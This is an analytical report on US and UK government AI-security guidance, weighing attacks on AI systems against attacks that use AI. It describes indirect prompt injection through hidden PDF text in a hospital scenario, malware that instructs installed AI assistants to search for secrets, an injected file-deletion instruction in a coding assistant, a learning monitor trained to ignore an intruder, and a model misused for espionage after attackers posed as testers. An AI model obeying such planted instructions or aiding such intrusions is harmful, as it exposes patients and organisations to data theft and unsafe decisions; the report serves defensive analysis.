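Input validation is more likely to work. The NSA and its partners recommend it specifically against prompt injection, and the Code also requires checks on inputs. The hospital could compare the text stored in the PDF with the text visible on the page, and hold back any letter where the two differ. This would catch white text on a white background, but not an instruction in ordinary black type.

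If the instruction gets through, the hospital has to rely on the limits it has set on the model's permissions. The Code says developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must assess the risk of each. A model that summarises letters doesn't need to send email. It may need the record of the patient named in the letter, but not those of the previous ten. With these limits, the model would have no way to send the records out even if it followed the hidden instruction. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every connection and permission, then asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. The joint guidance recommends least privilege and protected boundaries around the AI system, so a careful reader could reach the same design, but it has no equally direct rule about the model's own permissions.

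Logs would help the hospital work out afterwards what the model read and did, but they might not raise an alarm in time, because a single letter doesn't look like a flood of repetitive inputs. The Code also requires incident and recovery plans. For a chatbot under attack, Sotiropoulos suggests temporarily switching off automated responses. In the hospital's case, staff would go back to reading the letters themselves.

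A serious risk remains even if the model can't send anything. Hidden text could make it leave out an allergy or describe an urgent case as routine, and the summary would look normal. Narrow permissions don't help, because the hospital bought the model to write summaries. A clinician could check each summary against the letter, but that would lose much of the time saved. The hospital might reasonably compromise by having staff read the original letter before anyone lowers a patient's priority. Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk in recruitment and a low one in summarising internal documents. The hospital's case is closer to recruitment, because outsiders write the letters and important decisions follow from them. DSIT accepts in the Code that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied its controls.

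Later joint guidance from the same group of agencies expands on subjects that the 2024 text treated briefly. Guidance on AI data, published in May 2025, covers in more detail how to track where data came from and use digital signatures to detect changes to it. In December 2025 the agencies published guidance on industrial systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines, where human oversight is important because a wrong output can injure someone. Guidance on agents followed in 2026. It comes closer than the earlier American-led advice to addressing the hospital's main problem, which is how much a model should be able to do without a person's approval.

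### Cost and adoption

There is little evidence on cost. DSIT asked organisations whether the Code would have financial or other implications for them. Of the 65 that answered, 62% said yes, 15% said no and the rest didn't know. DSIT asked for data, but very few provided any. Respondents also worried about staff time and the difficulty of finding people who understand both AI and security.

DSIT replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. This may well be true for a hospital, but the comparison also needs an estimate of how likely an attack is and how much the Code would reduce that likelihood. On skills, DSIT commissioned a study of the British market and found a significant number of firms selling services that correspond to parts of the Code, so smaller organisations can buy help if they can afford it.

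The clearest adoption so far is by standards bodies, which shows that the text has official support but not that companies have changed their systems. Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, that the Code remains optional in Britain. Sotiropoulos advises buyers to ask their cloud and model suppliers for evidence that they comply, but his guide doesn't cover how to verify compliance with each provision, which he leaves to standards bodies and the certification industry. ETSI points to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing systems against the standard. A buyer who doesn't ask for such an assessment will often have only the supplier's claim that it complies.

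## How much weight do governments give to attacks on AI and to attacks that use AI?

NIST's taxonomy, the joint deployment guidance and the UK Code deal chiefly with attacks on AI, probably because there was less existing advice about them. Security agencies had been publishing advice for years on the ordinary defences needed against attacks that use AI, but much less on problems such as how to limit an AI assistant that reads strangers' emails. The focus on attacks on AI therefore doesn't show that the US and UK governments consider them the greater danger.

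The agencies' division of work supports this explanation. In its consultation, DSIT left risks that stem from AI to other parts of government. NIST is writing detailed controls for generative AI, predictive AI and agents, but as additions to a general catalogue that organisations already use against all kinds of intruders. A document's scope would show which threat its publisher ranks higher only if the publisher had to choose one, and NIST and the NCSC have each written about both.

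### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, put the threats side by side. Their draft builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of data or checking backups before using them. The authors consider each outcome under three headings:

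- Secure: protecting AI systems, along with their data and suppliers.
- Defend: using AI to improve an organisation's defences.
- Thwart: building resilience against AI-enabled attacks.

Under each heading, they propose a priority for the outcome. "High" outcomes should typically come first, given the resources available, and "Moderate" ones next. "Foundational" outcomes are generally important but may be less urgent, and the authors warn that the label does not mean low priority. A count of the ratings in the draft's six tables gives these totals:

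| Heading | High | Moderate | Foundational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Defend | 28 | 43 | 35 |
| Thwart | 24 | 44 | 38 |

The same outcome can have very different ratings under Thwart and Secure. Having a process for receiving and responding to vulnerability reports is rated High under Thwart, because AI helps attackers exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale, but only Foundational under Secure. Data inventories are rated Foundational under Thwart but High under Secure, where an unexplained change to a training set could be a sign of poisoning.

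This makes sense for the haulage firm, which needs to hear quickly about flaws in its remote-access software and has no training data to track. The low rating for vulnerability reports under Secure is harder to defend, because researchers keep finding new ways to manipulate models, and a developer with no good way to receive their reports will learn about these methods late.

The same pattern runs through the rest of the draft. Of the ten outcomes on suppliers, seven are High or Moderate under Secure but only two under Thwart, because AI systems depend heavily on other companies' data, models and computing power. Maintaining software and hardware is High under Thwart and Foundational under Secure. The draft often raises an outcome's priority under Thwart without changing what an organisation should do. For choosing and tracking responses to risk, for example, AI increases the baseline threat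 but the controls stay the same, according to the draft.

Nine outcomes are rated High under both Secure and Thwart. They include managing credentials, restricting permissions, training staff, keeping logs and finding the root cause of an incident. An organisation that can't do everything could reasonably start with these, since they help regardless of which threat turns out to be worse.

### Why the ratings do not rank the threats

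Thwart has one more High rating than Secure and 12 fewer Foundational ones. Each rating reflects how much an outcome contributes to the objective of its own heading, so these counts don't show that NIST considers AI-enabled attacks more urgent than attacks on AI. They also don't show which kind of attack is more likely or would do more damage.

Defend has the most High ratings, but an organisation is hardly in more danger from failing to adopt AI for defence than from the attacks themselves, so the totals are a poor measure of danger. Megas and colleagues also call the ratings subjective, and invite organisations to change them, remove a heading or deal with one heading at a time.

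Each organisation therefore has to decide how much each heading matters to it. The haulage firm can give Secure little weight for now. But when NIST released the draft, co-author Barbara Cuthill said that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three.

The supporting literature is also uneven. NIST says in about 40 of the Thwart entries that it is still waiting for suggestions of AI-specific references, but only once under Secure. This may mean that researchers have written less about defending against AI-enabled attacks, or that NIST had made less progress on that part of the draft, but it is not evidence that the attacks are less dangerous.

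### The draft since January 2026

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes of the discussion, including governance problems, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, and opportunities to use AI for defence. Participants also discussed the need for consistent terms, whether the Profile would remain stable over time, and ideas for more specific guidance, such as worked use cases.

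The draft can be criticised on each of the last three points. It deliberately leaves "AI" undefined so that the text will last, and its glossary has not yet been written. A single Secure rating therefore has to cover both a spam filter and an agent that can spend money. Many entries also give a priority and then state only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so a small firm learns that something is urgent but not what to do differently. Stability is harder to provide, because a company that plans its budget around the ratings needs them to stay the same, while the draft itself advises updating AI policies more often because the threats change so fast.

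The ratings could still change a good deal, because the December 2025 text is a preliminary draft and NIST is still reviewing comments on it. NIST planned to release the initial public draft in 2026. According to NIST (2026), the workshop has been instrumental in creating the next draft, and one of the working sessions that followed in spring covered formats for different readers.

### The NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2027

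A government's threat assessments show its view of danger better than its checklists do. In May 2025 the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which uses the British intelligence community's standard terms for probability. "Almost certain" means roughly 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50% and "unlikely" 25–35%.

Most of the key judgements are about attackers who use AI. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and so make cyber threats more frequent and intense. It thought AI tools were highly likely to give more states and criminals the ability to break into systems. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep up. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation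 had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. The same concern led NIST to rate vulnerability reports High under Thwart.

The assessment also covers attacks on AI. The NCSC judged it almost certain that the spread of AI through British technology, particularly in critical infrastructure with weak security, would give attackers more targets. It named prompt injection, software flaws and supply chain attacks as methods that could already let attackers use an AI system to reach the wider network.

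The NCSC's assessment gives more space to attacks that use AI than to attacks on AI, partly because it set out to assess how AI would change the cyber threat. Its probability terms don't show which kind of attack it considers more serious, because it uses "almost certain" for both and the term describes likelihood rather than harm.

The NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. But within months, an AI company reported a campaign in which people did very little of the work.

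### What the incidents show

Anthropic (2025) described that campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which NIST cites in the draft Profile. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Claude's output also included credentials that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check it. The campaign was strictly consistent with the NCSC's judgement because it wasn't fully automated, but it left much less for skilled people to do.

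There are also documented attacks on AI. In July 2025 someone slipped instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into a release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. Amazon Web Services reported in a security bulletin that the code had reached users but that a syntax error stopped it from running. The following month, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware looked for AI assistants installed on the victim's computer and told them to search for passwords and other secrets, according to *s1ngularity* (2025) by the security firm Wiz.

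These cases show that both kinds of attack happen outside the laboratory and how they work, but not which is more common. The victim of an AI-enabled attack sees the malware or the phishing email and usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. Megas and colleagues expect many such attacks to go undetected until defenders better understand how attackers use AI. They want investigators to look explicitly for signs of AI use, such as unusual speed and scale. A company like Anthropic can see misuse on its own service, but nobody can see it in the same way when a criminal runs a model on their own computer.

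Attacks on AI are easy to miss for a different reason. If hidden text makes the hospital's model describe an urgent case as routine, staff may assume the model made an ordinary mistake. But published reports can overstate the problem, because researchers announce many weaknesses that no criminal has yet used.

In its 2025 annual review, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August, up from 89 the year before. The total doesn't separate incidents in which attackers used AI from the rest, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

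Even perfect counts of attacks would need to be compared with the number of firms exposed to each kind. Suppose that 1,000 firms run AI assistants and ten of them suffer an attack on the assistant, while 50 firms out of 100,000 suffer an AI-enabled attack. The AI-enabled attacks are five times as numerous, but a firm with an assistant has a 1% chance of an attack on it, against a 0.05% chance of an AI-enabled attack. A government worried about total harm and a retailer deciding what to fix first could therefore draw different priorities from the same figures. Some cases would also count as both kinds of attack. The group that misused Claude got round its limits by pretending to work for a security firm doing legitimate tests, which is misuse enablement, and then used it to attack other organisations.

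### Does protecting AI also limit attacks that use it?

That overlap suggests a reason to secure AI systems first. A thief who copies a model's weights can escape the developer's safeguards and monitoring. If the model is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, the thief can use it to attack organisations that have never dealt with the developer. Securing one set of weights could therefore protect many organisations.

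Megas and colleagues similarly argue that the work under each of their three headings supports the other two, but they mostly describe a single organisation, whose secure systems make its other defences more reliable. When a developer protects its model weights from theft, it pays for the protection, but strangers receive much of the benefit. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little, which is a weakness in any voluntary code that lets companies judge what is "proportionate".

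The obvious objection is that attackers can download a model instead of stealing one. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and nobody can monitor every copy or recall them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models trail the leading ones by six to seven months on cyber abilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap holds, a thief who steals a leading model today gains abilities that anyone will be able to download in about half a year.

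This considerably weakens the argument from stolen weights, but a six-month lead is still useful. Defenders with early access to a strong model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Six months is plenty of time for a software company that can send out a patch overnight, but a hospital with old equipment that it can't easily replace may need longer. Developers also renew their lead with each new model, while a stolen copy becomes outdated. A gap measured between released models would also understate what a thief could gain from a stronger model that a developer had kept for internal use.

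The objection is much weaker when applied to hijacked systems. The attacker who emailed the retailer wanted the assistant's authority to issue refunds, which no downloadable model has. The Nx attackers likewise used AI assistants that already had access to their victims' files. Megas and colleagues also describe a network monitor that keeps learning from daily activity. An intruder repeatedly triggers its alarm without doing any damage, until the monitor treats the behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it. The intruder can then use the same behaviour in a real attack.

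Protecting AI therefore reduces AI-enabled attacks in two ways. Stopping attackers from stealing weights or bypassing a model's limits delays their access to the strongest models, probably by months. Restricting what a deployed system can do denies attackers opportunities they can't get elsewhere, and this benefit doesn't shrink as open-weight models improve. The haulage firm still needs ordinary defences, because attackers can use open-weight models or no AI at all.

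### Government action in late 2026

US guidance also covers incidents that are neither attacks on AI nor attacks that use AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), published in October, is voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take.

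In early December, the concern was what AI might discover. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

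The reported request goes much further than the NSA's 2024 advice on deploying AI, which recommended controls that any organisation could adopt or ignore. This time the agency reportedly asked two named companies to stop a line of research, before anyone was known to have used the results in an attack. It evidently took this offensive capability very seriously. But weaknesses in encryption matter to the NSA both for gathering foreign intelligence and for protecting government systems, and one request about cryptography can't show how it ranks AI-enabled attacks in general.

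The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favoured careful disclosure, but warned that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The open-weight estimate gives her argument some support, although it measures hacking ability, and mathematical research may spread at a different speed. If other researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause helps only if defenders use it to replace the vulnerable encryption. They need cryptographic research to know what to replace it with.
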